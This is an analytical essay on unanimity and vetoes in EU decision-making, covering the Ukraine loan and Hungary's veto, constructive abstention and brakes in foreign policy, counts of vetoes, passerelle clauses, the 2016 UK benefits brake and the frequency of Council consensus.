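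Viktor Orbán's party lost the Hungarian election on 12 April to Péter Magyar's. Hungary lifted its veto on 22 April, and EU ambassadors cleared the loan the same day without debate (The Brussels Times, *EU backs €90 billion loan for Ukraine as Hungary lifts veto*). The Council adopted it on 23 April (Agence Europe, *EU loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027 firmly on track*). Ukraine received the first payment, of €3.2 billion, in June (Euronews, *Ukraine gets €3.2 billion from EU support loan, von der Leyen says*, 2026).

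The election may have ended the deadlock, but oil had also begun to flow through the pipeline again shortly before the approval, and Michigan Public links the end of the deadlock to that. The two events came too close together to separate their effects. If the oil was decisive, Hungary's veto worked without Hungary giving up anything in the loan negotiations, whereas if the election was, the other governments had Hungarian voters to thank. In both cases, the 24 waited two months for the guarantee and got it only when Hungary gave way.

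### What happens to a blocker's leverage

A state with a veto can ask for a share of everything the other states stand to gain, unless they can go ahead without it. Suppose a law is worth 100 to the others if every state joins and 80 if one stays out. If they need that state's consent, it can demand concessions worth almost 100. If they can go ahead without it, they should offer no more than 20, the extra value of having it inside. Enhanced cooperation also takes time and effort, so in practice the objector can ask for a little more.

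The patent fits this account well. Spain and Italy mattered as markets, but the other 25 states could have a useful patent without them and did not change its language rules to win them over. Once the system was certain to go ahead, Italy had little to gain by staying outside, where it had no vote on how the participants ran it.

An objector keeps most of its leverage when the project is worth little without it. If the law in the example were worth only 10 to a partial group, the objector could still ask for nearly 90. The transaction tax came close to this, because London was Europe's largest financial centre and trading could move there. The Ukraine loan did not need Hungarian money, but as designed it needed Hungary's vote, which restored most of Hungary's leverage.

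An objector that stays outside has a reason to join later if the group's success leaves it worse off, as a country might fear when investment moves to its neighbours. But sometimes an outsider benefits from what the others do without paying for it. The three governments outside the loan had declined to share its cost, although a Ukrainian collapse would have affected their security too. They wanted to stay out, so the threat of being left behind could not change their position.

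In November 2026 the Commission proposed a further loan of up to €45 billion for 2027. EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* reported that Bulgaria now planned to stay out along with the original three, and observed that the earlier exemption had made new ones hard to refuse. All four countries receive more from the EU budget than they pay in.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany, the largest contributor, would not approve the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 unless every member helped to finance Ukraine. That budget also needs unanimity, so Merz was using one veto to try to make another group of states give up their exemption. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, called it blackmail. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, complained that Czechia would lose €3.2 billion under the new budget and refused to approve another loan until the money came back (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured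 EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).

The leaders' summit on 26–27 November ended without a deal on either the loan or the budget. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said that 24 states supported the loan, although B.T. adds that Bulgaria would join only the non-military part. Twenty-four states were enough for the loan, but its guarantee again needed all 27, as Eyal points out, so the EU had returned to the arrangement that failed in February. The leaders are due to take it up again in mid-December.

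Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies in Vienna quoted by Kiorri, warns that governments that see a blocker rewarded will try blocking too. Enhanced cooperation avoids that danger only if the group can finish without the blocker's consent. Otherwise the blocker can win concessions twice, first for letting the others start and again for letting them finish.

### Does the Union split into tiers?

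The oldest objection to enhanced cooperation is that it divides the EU into states that move ahead and those that lag behind. Nguyen sees this division in the European Council's statements, which now sometimes come in two parts, one from all 27 leaders and another on Ukraine from 26, and thinks it makes the Union look unable to act as one. A small state may also worry that a group of large states will write the rules first and invite it to join only when nothing is left to negotiate, which is roughly what happened to Italy over patents.

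Defenders reply that the groups overlap rather than form a hierarchy. Spain is outside the patent but belongs to the other five. Hungary joined the divorce rules and the patent. Every member takes part in at least two of the six projects, and three of the groups have gained members since they began. Eight states, among them Germany, France and Italy, belong to all six and form a core of sorts, though it does not include the Netherlands, a founding member.

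They can also point to what governments do when EU procedures offer no way round a veto. In December 2011 Britain refused to change the EU treaties to tighten the rules on national budgets. The following March, 25 other states signed a separate treaty outside EU law, with a much smaller role for the European Parliament. Enhanced cooperation at least keeps Parliament and the Court involved and gives states that stay out a legal right to join.

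This defence is strongest for the patent and the divorce rules, where a state that stayed out can join later on the same terms as everyone else. It is weaker for the Ukraine loan, because a government that joined late would take on a share of the debt for money already spent, and would have less reason to join the longer it waited.

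## Abstention, brakes and vetoes in foreign and security policy

Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union gives a government that opposes a foreign policy decision two options besides voting no. It can abstain and let the others go ahead or, for the few decisions that ministers may take by majority, use an emergency brake to stop the vote. Governments have rarely used either. Usually the objector votes no, or threatens to, and the others look for a concession or a way to act without its agreement. They can't use enhanced cooperation for this, because the Council would have to authorise the smaller group unanimously.

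### Standing aside

Foreign policy decisions include sanctions, statements on the Union's behalf, and civilian or military missions abroad. Article 31 requires unanimity for nearly all of them, whether ministers or heads of government are deciding. Procedural questions need only a simple majority.

In constructive abstention, a government abstains and makes a formal declaration, which frees it from applying the decision. The other members must respect its position.

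Under the treaty, the decision fails if the states making such declarations make up both at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population, which today means at least nine states with about 150.7 million people. Germany, France and Italy could all abstain this way without stopping a decision, because they are only three states. The thirteen smallest states could too, because they have less than a tenth of the population.

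| What one government does | What happens to the decision | What the government must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | It passes | Apply it |
| Abstains with a formal declaration | It passes, unless the abstainers reach the ceiling | Avoid obstructing it |
| Votes against, where unanimity applies | It fails | Nothing |
| Pleads vital reasons, where a majority would be enough | Ministers do not vote | Discuss a solution with the EU's foreign policy chief |

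In *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, Guillaume Duval (2026) reads the ceiling as a kind of enlarged majority, under which 18 states with two thirds of the population can commit the Union. But this works only if every government that disagrees abstains, since a single vote against still blocks the decision. The figure of 18 is also too high, because the votes of 14 states would be enough if the 13 smallest abstained with declarations.

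Kiorri counts two uses of constructive abstention. In 2008 Cyprus, which does not recognise Kosovo as a state, abstained when the EU launched a police and justice mission there. In 2022 Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on lethal aid to Ukraine from the European Peace Facility, a fund that member states finance outside the EU budget. They did not want to pay for weapons themselves or to stop the others from doing so.

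Constructive abstention has probably been used on more than two decisions. In October 2022 EU ministers agreed to train about 15,000 Ukrainian soldiers, and Hungary Today reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had opted for constructive abstention. He announced the same choice on a €1 billion plan to supply artillery ammunition, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Hungary will not participate in the arms transfers to Ukraine*. These two cases would bring the total to four. A minister may use the term loosely at a press conference, and only the Council's records can show whether Hungary made the formal declaration. But Hungary had good reason to make one, because an ordinary abstention would not have exempted it from applying the decisions.

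In all four cases the other states could send the staff, money or weapons without the abstainer. Abstention is harder to apply to sanctions. The Council usually imposes economic sanctions through two acts, a foreign policy decision and a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Lawyers have debated whether a declaration on the decision also exempts a state from the regulation. If it doesn't, the abstaining state has to enforce the sanctions anyway, but if it does, traders may be able to evade them through that country.

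### The vital-policy brake

The Council may make foreign policy decisions by qualified majority in four cases: when it acts on a European Council decision about the Union's strategic interests, when it acts on a proposal that the European Council has asked the foreign policy chief to make, when it implements an earlier foreign policy decision, and when it appoints a special representative (an envoy for a particular region or problem). In the first two cases the heads of government have already had a chance to object. None of the four covers decisions with military or defence implications.

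Even here, one government can prevent the vote if its minister declares that it intends to oppose the decision for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, must then look for a solution acceptable to that government. If none is found, the Council may, by qualified majority, ask the European Council to decide. The European Council decides unanimously, so the objecting state's leader can block the decision there as well.

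The treaty sets no deadline for these steps. If ministers do not refer the matter to the leaders, the decision remains pending. Unlike under the criminal law brake, nine states can't automatically go ahead on their own. The government must state its reasons, but the treaty gives nobody the power to reject them, and the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction over foreign policy. The brake therefore protects a state almost as well as unanimity does. The main difference is that the state has to explain itself and go through mediation.

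An earlier version, in the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, required only "important" reasons. The Lisbon Treaty raised the standard to "vital" reasons and added the High Representative as mediator.

No use of the brake is publicly known. This is weaker evidence that the brake has never been used than the lack of known cases is for the criminal law brake, because an objection here would not interrupt a procedure involving the European Parliament. A minister could cite vital reasons in a closed meeting and settle the matter privately. But governments have also had few occasions to use the brake. Duval reports that most of them have resisted making majority votes normal practice in foreign policy, partly to protect their own vetoes. They also worry that objectors would refer the details of every measure to the European Council and overload it.

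### Agreement through vaguer texts

The mediation step assumes that the High Representative can turn a majority into unanimity. George Tsebelis (2013), in *Bridging Qualified Majority and Unanimity Decision-Making in the EU*, uses a simple model to explain how. Each of seven governments has a preferred policy, shown as a point on a map, and favours proposals closer to that point. Five governments make a majority. The mediator starts with a proposal near the middle of the map that no group of five would agree to change. The mediator then asks the dissenters what they object to and makes small adjustments, since large ones would lose the majority.

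The other method is to make the text less precise, so that governments with different policies can all comply with it. Tsebelis lists four ways to do this: add conditions, drop goals, drop the means of reaching goals, or postpone the start date. A government that would vote against a firm commitment can accept one that starts years later or allows it an exception.

Tsebelis had no successive drafts of foreign policy decisions to compare, so the evidence comes from seven ordinary bills of the 1990s. For three of them, on laying hens, beef and milk, the Council could accept the Commission's proposal by qualified majority but needed unanimity to amend it. In the milk bill, the Commission proposed a ceiling on payments per hectare that would rise in three steps from 2000. The final law kept only the last step, moved it to 2005 and deleted a definition of permanent pasture.

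Of 125 significant amendments to these three bills, 52 made the text less precise. Tsebelis compared the three with four other bills, where amending the proposal required no larger majority than accepting it. He estimated the chance of a loosening amendment at 52% for the three bills and 40% for the other four.

The comparison leaves out 35 amendments that ministers dropped altogether. With those included, the rates are about 42% and 38%, so most of the difference disappears. One argument for excluding them is that a failed amendment can't show how governments reached agreement. But the result depends on this choice and comes from only seven bills, none of which concerned foreign policy, so it is only modest support for the theory.

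Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, argues that the EU's diplomatic service expects vetoes and therefore tends to propose unambitious statements from the start. If so, comparing a statement's first draft with its final text would understate how much the unanimity rule had weakened it, because the draft was already vague.

### How many vetoes

The most widely cited count of vetoes comes from Michal Ovádek, who lectures on European institutions at University College London. *The unanimity trap*, a 2026 Euronews article by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, reports 48 vetoes. Hungary cast 21, Poland seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria two each. Other states cast the rest.

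On *euverse*, a website of EU statistics, Ovádek describes the data as vetoes on Council files since 2010, "hand-curated from the public record". The count covers budget and enlargement decisions as well as foreign policy. It includes only vetoes that governments carried out, which Ovádek (2025) calls the peak of an iceberg of threats. Between 2011 and March 2025 Hungary cast 18 vetoes, more than twice as many as any other state, and half of them in or after October 2023.

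It isn't entirely clear what counts as one veto in these data. Kiorri and Yilmaz, in *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes*, write that Hungary has used its veto 21 times "across 38 issues", which is hard to make sense of if both figures describe Hungary alone. If the 38 issues are those disputed by all states together, then in some cases several governments vetoed the same decision, and the 48 vetoes blocked fewer than 48 decisions.

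Research for the European Parliament, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, found at least 30 vetoes in foreign and security policy alone between 2016 and 2022. Carnegie thinks even this is probably too low, yet it is already difficult to reconcile with Ovádek's count of 48 vetoes across all subjects. Hungary appears to have cast about 12 of those 48 since October 2023, which leaves at most 36 for the years before. If 30 of these were foreign policy vetoes from 2016 to 2022, only six would remain for all the other years and subjects. The Parliament's researchers probably used a looser definition, since their figure includes vetoes that only delayed a decision.

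Both totals are small for a Union in which every government can block almost any foreign policy decision. In an Oxford thesis, *The prohibition on veto use*, Raissar (2025) looks for the reason in negotiations over sanctions on Russia, Belarus and Turkey. Using official documents and interviews with diplomats, Raissar argues that governments follow an informal rule against using the veto, except to protect national interests that others accept as vital. They often agree to sanctions they would rather block, because they expect their partners to retaliate if they don't.

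In sanctions policy the treaty gives every government a veto, but custom limits it to vital interests. These are roughly the same interests covered by the Luxembourg compromise, which from 1966 gave governments a customary veto that the treaty denied them. Hungary's record since 2023 suggests that the custom limiting sanctions vetoes does little to restrain a government that is willing to accept retaliation.

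### Vetoes in exchange for something else

The informal rule is under most strain when a government blocks a decision it does not really object to. In autumn 2020, Cyprus vetoed sanctions on Belarus, where the authorities had cracked down on protests after a disputed election. SWP, a research institute in Berlin, points out that Cyprus did not oppose the sanctions as such. It wanted the EU to act against Turkey, which was exploring for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. At the start of October, EU leaders agreed on a statement warning Turkey of possible sanctions, and Cyprus lifted its veto.

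Hungary may have gained money by threatening a veto. By late 2023 the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary over the rule of law, and its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. On 13 December, the day before EU leaders met, the Commission released about €10 billion. The next day Orbán let the talks go ahead. The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts, and the timing alone doesn't prove a trade. But Ovádek argues that veto threats do lead the EU to pay out funds it would otherwise have withheld.

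Cyprus linked the two subjects fairly openly. Hungary concealed the link, according to Patrick Müller, the Vienna professor whom Heinz and Batista Cabanas interviewed. They explain that a government that admitted the link would weaken its position by admitting to misusing its veto. A government hiding the link therefore insists that it objects to the decision itself. Other governments can't easily disprove this, because a plain veto requires no reasons.

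A government may also use its veto to appeal to voters at home. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre told the same reporters that governments often use the veto near elections, to show that they are standing up to Brussels. A concession may not satisfy such a government, because it benefits from the dispute itself.

### Ways around a veto

In December 2023, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, an episode journalists call the "coffee break". An abstention would have had the same effect, but by leaving he could tell Hungarians that he had taken no part. This method works only if the objector cooperates. Hungary also gave up little, since membership talks need unanimous agreement at many later stages. Later at the same summit, Orbán blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine.

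In December 2025 the EU changed the legal basis for its freeze on Russian assets and made the freeze indefinite. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council take emergency economic measures by qualified majority. Gros (2025) explains in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* that the freeze had previously needed unanimous renewal every six months, like other sanctions on Russia.

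Hungary had no veto over this measure, because Article 122 requires only a qualified majority. Gros nevertheless describes it as a case in which Hungary chose not to use its veto. Gros also took Hungary's acceptance of the Ukraine loan that month as a sign that obstruction was no longer worthwhile, but Hungary blocked the loan two months later.

Kiorri reports that legal experts are sharply divided over this use of Article 122. Supporters consider it a legitimate response to a real crisis. Critics object that the treaty doesn't define how serious an emergency must be, which leaves the article open to abuse. When Kiorri wrote, no court had annulled such a measure, but the number of court cases was growing.

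The same approach is spreading to other subjects. Ovádek cites defence procurement, which the EU increasingly treats as part of the single market, where a qualified majority is enough. In the summer of 2026 some governments tried to restrict imports from Israeli settlements through trade policy, which also allows majority votes, because sanctions would have needed unanimity. Ovádek warns that each such step loosens limits that member states deliberately wrote into the treaties.

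A passerelle clause lets governments move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without amending the treaties. The general one, in Article 48(7) of the Treaty on European Union, covers most policies apart from defence. Using it requires the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can stop it within six months. Article 31(3) has a simpler clause for foreign policy, which needs only a unanimous decision by the European Council. Kiorri reports that governments have used neither since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

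A government that values its veto can use it to block a move to majority voting. In 2020 Josep Borrell, then High Representative, proposed that ministers carry out the EU's human rights action plan by qualified majority. According to Human Rights Watch, governments could not agree even on that. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Towards QMV in EU foreign policy* describes a proposal from the European Parliament to let a large majority activate the general clause, but that would require a treaty amendment, which every state would have to approve.

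Governments would give up less than they seem to fear by moving more subjects to qualified majority voting. The brake in Article 31(2) covers any "decision to be taken by qualified majority", so it would probably also apply to subjects moved under the foreign policy clause. A state could still stop a decision for a vital reason, but it would have to state that reason. That would make the veto harder to use as leverage, which may be why some governments prefer the present unanimity rule.

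Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend the voting rights of a state that seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in 2018, but it did not get past the first stage, in which the Council examines whether there is a clear risk of such a breach. The Council held one of the hearings in November 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022), and Hungary still had its vote when it blocked the Ukraine loan more than three years later.

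To suspend a state's votes under Article 7, the other heads of government must first agree unanimously that it has breached the EU's values. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes that a single ally of Hungary could therefore protect it. Nguyen told Kiorri that more than one government has always been at risk of suspension. Article 7 was also designed for a different problem, since a government with an excellent democratic record can trade its veto for concessions without breaching any of those values.

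The EU can also withhold funding from members that don't respect the rule of law, as it did with Hungary. Some governments want to extend this to states that systematically block decisions. But withholding the money from Hungary also gave Orbán something to demand in return for lifting a veto.

### The letter of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, a few months after Orbán's election defeat, the press reported that eleven governments had written to the High Representative, Kaja Kallas, asking for limits on the veto in foreign policy. They were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

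Eleven EU members proposed five principles, according to a Euronews report summarised in *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026). They said governments should make more use of constructive abstention, should not link foreign policy to "essentially unrelated" issues, and should give "valid and well-founded reasons" when they want to block a decision. They also wanted serious consultation when members disagree, and asked the EU to look at the treaty clauses that permit a move to majority voting.

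The request for reasons would bring the plain veto closer to the vital-policy brake, but it would not make the standard enforceable, because nobody would have the power to declare a reason invalid. The eleven governments wrote that the legal framework for their principles already existed, so they were in effect asking other governments to observe the custom Raissar describes.

The foreign policy passerelle requires the support of all 27 member states. The eleven signatories together have a little over 60% of the EU's population, so they would fall short even of a qualified majority. Italy, Poland and the three Baltic states did not sign. There is also little sign that the movement has grown. A group of governments in favour of majority voting in foreign policy, formed in 2023, also had eleven members in April 2024, according to SWP (2024).

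Foreign ministers discussed the matter in Ireland on 2 September, at an informal meeting that could not take decisions. *Unity versus unanimity* (Bonini, 2026) reports that Kallas described the choice as "unity versus unanimity" and said the EU had to be more agile. France, Spain and Romania again called for faster decisions. Two weeks later Kallas was more cautious about a Franco-German plan to reorganise the EU's diplomacy. She wanted governments to apply the existing rules consistently and saw no need for a new institutional model, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (*Berlin átszabná az uniós diplomáciát, Kaja Kallas azonban fékezi a nagy reformot*, 2026). No change in the voting rules is known to have followed.

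### The case for keeping the veto

Small states have the most to lose from majority voting. Jan Muś, an analyst of Central and South-Eastern Europe, argues in EUalive's *CFSP* (2026) that the veto gives them a formal protection that doesn't depend on their resources. Without it, a government has to influence the agenda, build coalitions and offer other states something in return. Large and rich countries have more diplomats and more to offer, so they would gain influence.

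Muś adds that the same decision can harm some members far more than others. Sanctions on an energy supplier, for example, hurt a country that depends on it more than one with several alternatives. A majority mostly of countries with alternatives could therefore impose a heavy burden on the few without them. Muś nevertheless accepts that the EU needs more flexible rules and sees a place for constructive abstention and carefully designed majority votes.

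Another argument for unanimity is that joint decisions carry more weight when every government has agreed to them. Even the eleven signatories called consensus an important source of the Union's legitimacy. The EU has also been able to act under the unanimity rule. Human Rights Watch, which wants to abolish the veto, lists sanctions and similar measures that governments adopted under this rule against Russia, Belarus, Myanmar, Venezuela and several other countries.

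Its main objection is that the rule makes the Union easy to manipulate from outside, because a foreign government needs to win over only one of 27 members. This also counts against the small states' case, because a small country with a large foreign investor or a single gas supplier may need the veto most but is also the easiest for an outside power to pressure.

The European Liberal Forum (2026), a think tank linked to Europe's liberal parties, suggests a compromise in which several states would have to combine their vetoes to stop a decision. A foreign government that wanted to block a decision would then have to win over more than one member, and a state that wanted concessions on an unrelated matter would have to find partners. But the requirement would also prevent a government from using a veto alone to protect a serious interest that no other member shares. Cyprus, for example, might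 be unable to stop a decision about Turkey that threatened Cypriot security.

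## The brake on in-work benefits offered to the United Kingdom in 2016

The emergency brakes in the treaties let one government hold up a decision the Council has not yet taken. In February 2016 EU leaders offered Britain a different kind of brake, which would have suspended an existing rule that gave workers from other member states the same benefits as British workers. Britain could have requested this brake, but the Council would have decided whether to apply it. The offer lapsed when British voters chose to leave the EU that June.

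### What Cameron asked for

David Cameron had promised a referendum on EU membership and wanted better terms to put to voters. He set out his demands in 10 Downing Street's *A New Settlement for the United Kingdom in a Reformed European Union* (2015), a letter to Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council. He wrote that net migration was over 300,000 a year, and that people arriving from the EU should have to live and contribute in Britain for four years before they qualified for in-work benefits or social housing. He also wanted to stop paying child benefit for children living abroad.

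In-work benefits, such as tax credits and housing benefit, top up the incomes of low earners. EU citizens with genuine jobs could claim them on the same terms as British citizens. A four-year wait for foreigners alone would have ended that equality. In December 2015 Tusk reported that there was "presently no consensus" on the wait, according to City AM.

Tusk's draft of 2 February offered a temporary exception instead. In his covering letter (European Council, 2016), he told the other leaders that he had not gone against the principles on which the European project was founded. On child benefit, the draft offered Britain only an option to adjust payments to conditions in the country where the child lived.

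The main question left for the summit was how long the exception could last. Britain wanted seven years with two extensions of three years each, as IPPR's *Deal closing in for UK and EU* (2016) reported on the last day of talks. Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia first proposed five, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Emergency brake* (2016). The leaders settled on seven years without extensions. Older member states had also been able to restrict workers from the countries that joined in 2004 for seven years, but Britain had let them in immediately.

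### From notification to authorisation

The leaders' decision, which the European Council (2016) published with the conclusions of its 18–19 February summit, sets out the procedure. Nobody could have used the brake immediately, because it needed a new law. The Commission promised to propose an amendment to the EU regulation on the free movement of workers, and governments promised to do all they could to adopt the amendment quickly. Peers (2016) pointed out in *Renegotiation by the United Kingdom of its constitutional relationship* that the European Parliament, which was not a party to the deal, also had to agree.

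Under that law, a state would first notify the Commission and the Council of an exceptionally large inflow of workers from other member states over an extended period. It would also have to claim that the inflow was affecting essential aspects of its social security system, causing serious and lasting difficulties in its labour market, or putting excessive pressure on its public services.

The Commission would then examine the notification and the reasons given. If the Commission made a proposal, the Council "could" authorise restrictions but did not have to. Under the Article 48 brake on social security, by contrast, a government can suspend a draft law by its own declaration.

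The decision did not specify a voting rule for the Council. Peers presumed that a qualified majority would be enough, in which case no single state could have vetoed a British request. But a qualified majority required 16 of the 28 member states, so the thirteen countries that had joined since 2004, among them Poland and Romania, could have blocked the request if none of them had supported it.

With the Council's permission, Britain could have limited non-contributory in-work benefits (those that do not depend on what a worker has paid in). The limits could have applied to each newly arrived worker for up to four years from the start of employment. Britain could have paid nothing at first but would have had to increase access gradually over that period, whereas Cameron had sought to withhold the benefits for the full four years.

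The authorisation would have covered workers who arrived during a seven-year period. Someone who arrived near the end of it could apparently have faced limits until the eleventh year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) described the seven years as non-renewable, but the decision did not expressly rule out a second application. Peers thought the new law should settle how soon a state could apply again. The law would also have had to define a new arrival, for instance by setting how long a Polish worker had to spend back in Poland before counting as new on returning to Britain.

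### A test that Britain had passed in advance

The Commission removed much of the uncertainty for Britain in a declaration attached to the settlement. It considered that Britain already faced the kind of exceptional situation the brake was meant for, and could therefore use it "in the full expectation of obtaining approval". The British government told Parliament that the country "already qualifies" and could apply the restrictions shortly after the referendum, according to Parallel Parliament.

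Negotiators also adjusted the test to fit Britain. NIESR's *The EU deal*, a commentary from a London economic research institute, quotes the draft of 2 February at length. The final text adds to that draft that an exceptional inflow can result from "past policies following previous EU enlargements". The Commission also added to its declaration that Britain had not made full use of the transitional limits on workers from new member states. This point helped explain why so many workers had come, but it was not evidence that they had strained public services or the benefits system.

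Such evidence was hard to find. *Many unanswered questions on emergency brake* (2016), from the British think tank IPPR, found little sign that EU migrants placed a heavy burden on the welfare system, and noted that unemployment was at a ten-year low. It accepted that the size of the inflow alone might serve as an objective justification. An article published by the LSE (2016) explained that proving a strain on social security would require separating the effects of migration from those of an ageing population and changes in government budgets.

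The Commission's assurance did not bind the Council. Peers found no sign in the deal that the other governments agreed that Britain qualified. NIESR added that those governments might approve the request but insist that workers get some benefits much sooner than Britain wanted.

An evidence test with an outside decision-maker should prevent a state from judging its own case. But Cameron could hardly have campaigned on a brake that Britain might not be allowed to use, so the Commission in effect approved the first request before the rule existed. The case is therefore a poor guide to how strictly anyone would have applied the test to a state without such a promise, or to a second British request. The promise also did not reassure everyone it was meant to. IPPR's *Statement on EU deal* reported that research participants in Peterborough were unimpressed, particularly when they learned that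 other member states had to authorise the brake.

### How much it would have reduced migration

Cameron wanted the brake to reduce migration, but most new arrivals did not claim the benefits it would have restricted. *EU Migration, Welfare Benefits and EU Membership* (Sumption and Altorjai, 2016), a report for Oxford's Migration Observatory, estimated that between 10% and 20% of EU adults who had arrived within the previous four years were receiving tax credits in early 2014. The range is wide because people under-report benefits in surveys and the tax authority's records don't show how many recent arrivals there were.

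The British government had published a much higher figure of about 40%. It referred to March 2013, covered out-of-work benefits as well, and counted everyone in a household with a claim, including children. When Sumption and Altorjai applied the same method to adults only, the share fell to 31–36%.

The brake would have affected only some of the EU families on tax credits. In March 2014 there were 317,700 claims from families with at least one EU adult, and in about 61,000 of these all the adults had arrived within the previous four years. Couples with one partner who had arrived earlier would probably have kept their entitlement. The average award to a family with a recent arrival was £5,900 a year, so denying all tax credits to the 61,000 families would have saved very roughly £360 million a year, a little over 1% of Britain's tax credit bill.

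Most of the loss would have fallen on parents, who made up more than 90% of the tax credit recipients from EU and neighbouring countries. A single person without children on the minimum wage stopped qualifying for tax credits at about 38 hours of work a week. A couple with two children, both working 35 hours a week at that wage and paying £150 a week for childcare, could receive nearly £9,000 a year. The brake might have affected such a family's decision to move, but few new arrivals had children.

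Other experts also expected little effect. In *Oral evidence* (2015), the Treasury Committee asked Stephen Nickell of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, what tighter benefit rules would do to EU migration, and he answered "not much". He admitted he had not investigated the question, and said bigger income gaps between countries do generally attract more migrants. NIESR thought a recovery in the eurozone would matter far more than the brake.

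Migration Watch UK's *The impact of in-work benefit restrictions on EU migrants to the UK* came to a similar conclusion. It pointed out that half of new arrivals from the EU were single and another quarter were couples without children, and that both groups could claim little. Migration Watch UK campaigns for lower immigration, so it had a reason to call the measure too weak, but its argument agrees with the Oxford figures.

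Nobody had direct evidence on whether benefits drew people to Britain. The government maintained that they did, and past benefit claims are an uncertain guide to what later migrants would have done. But 71% of the EU citizens who came for at least a year in the twelve months to September 2015 said they were coming for work, and most of these already had a job arranged.

### Whether the restrictions were lawful

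The brake might also have failed in court. EU law forbids member states to treat workers from other member states worse because of their nationality. A rule that singles out foreigners discriminates directly and is very hard to justify, but judges can accept indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages mainly foreigners, if the rule serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary.

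The settlement's restrictions targeted "newly arriving EU workers", which Peers read as direct discrimination. Peers (2016) had judged the changes to in-work benefits "highly vulnerable" in *Reading the small print*, a commentary on the earlier draft.

Lawmakers could have improved Britain's chances by also restricting benefits for British citizens who returned from abroad, which would have made the discrimination indirect. In June 2016 the Court of Justice accepted that Britain could protect its public finances by requiring EU citizens to have a right to reside before they received child benefit or child tax credit. The judges said this justification applied "in particular" to people who were not working. Peers thought those words left room for a similar argument about people with jobs, which Britain could have supported with the four-year limit and the gradual increase in benefits.

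*Donald Tusk faces the European Parliament on UK deal* (Tate, 2016) reports that Tusk told the Parliament the Court could not annul the settlement. Even if he was right, a worker who lost benefits could have challenged the new regulation or the British rules based on it. In a briefing quoted by the law firm Cooley, the House of Commons Library advised MPs that the leaders' decision did not bind the EU institutions and could not guarantee all the outcomes it envisaged.

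### A discussion right for one state, and the red card

The same settlement would have given states outside the euro more protection against being outvoted. The nineteen euro states alone had enough votes for a qualified majority, and Britain feared that they would write financial rules to suit their own banks. In his letter, Cameron asked for a safeguard but said explicitly that he was not seeking a veto.

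The Ioannina mechanism normally requires a sizeable group of objectors. The leaders agreed on a draft Council decision to supplement it, under which any one state outside the banking union (the common system for supervising and winding up banks) could oppose a majority vote. The Council would then have the same duty to look for a solution as under the Ioannina mechanism. The draft decision covered laws on the banking union and on further integration of the euro area, provided that all member states had a vote on them.

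The objecting state had to show how the draft breached principles listed in the settlement. One forbade discrimination against businesses because of their country's currency, and another protected non-euro states from paying for eurozone rescues. The chair could ask for a discussion among heads of government, but the text ruled out any result amounting to a veto. A lone objector could therefore have gained some time and a hearing from the other leaders. It would have gained less time in a financial crisis, because the Council had to take account of urgency.

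The "red card" was for national parliaments. They can already object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. Under the settlement, if objections sent within 12 weeks represented more than 55% of the parliaments' votes, ministers would discuss them and then stop work on the draft unless they amended it to meet the concerns.

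Each parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. With 28 members, a red card would have required 31 of the 56 votes, the equivalent of fifteen parliaments and one chamber of another. This was a high threshold, since thirteen governments could already block a law in the Council. Governments usually have the support of their parliaments, so a draft that drew so many objections would probably have lacked a qualified majority anyway. The red card would have mattered most when parliaments objected to a law that their own governments supported.

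### Why all of it lapsed

The leaders had agreed that the whole settlement would take effect on the day the British government informed the Council's secretary-general that the country had decided to remain, and would "cease to exist" if voters chose to leave. In the referendum on 23 June 2016, nearly 52% voted to leave.

The UN's treaty series, which reproduces the European Council's *Decision of the Heads of State or Government* (2016), lists 19 February 2016 as the date the decision entered into force. The offer may have bound the governments from that day, but the arrangements themselves never took effect, and the Commission had promised to propose the benefits law only once they did. Any member state could have applied to use the benefits brake, and every national parliament could have taken part in the red card procedure, so the other 27 countries did not get either one.

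## Whether the threat of a veto shapes decisions taken by consensus

In most Council votes where a qualified majority would be enough, no government votes against. Perhaps the majority gives in whenever one government objects, or perhaps the objector gives in because it expects to lose. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler called the first situation the "shadow of the veto", in which ministers negotiate knowing that any of them can stop the decision. He called the second the "shadow of the vote", in which they know that a majority can end the discussion. Either can lead to a unanimous result, so a count of votes can't show which one produced it.

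### How often ministers agree

*The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) reports that no government voted against in almost 83% of more than 1,300 public votes between December 2009 and September 2023, but all governments voted in favour in only 64%. At least one government abstained in the votes that make up the difference, so the lower figure is the better measure of full agreement.

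Unanimous decisions have become less common in the EU Council since the start of the war in Ukraine. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, an analysis by a firm that monitors EU politics, covers more than 1,700 decisions up to March 2025. From 2020 to 2022, ministers adopted over 70% of decisions unanimously. By early 2025 the share had fallen below 60%, lower than when Britain was a member and regularly dissented. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) extends the data through 2025 and reports the same trend.

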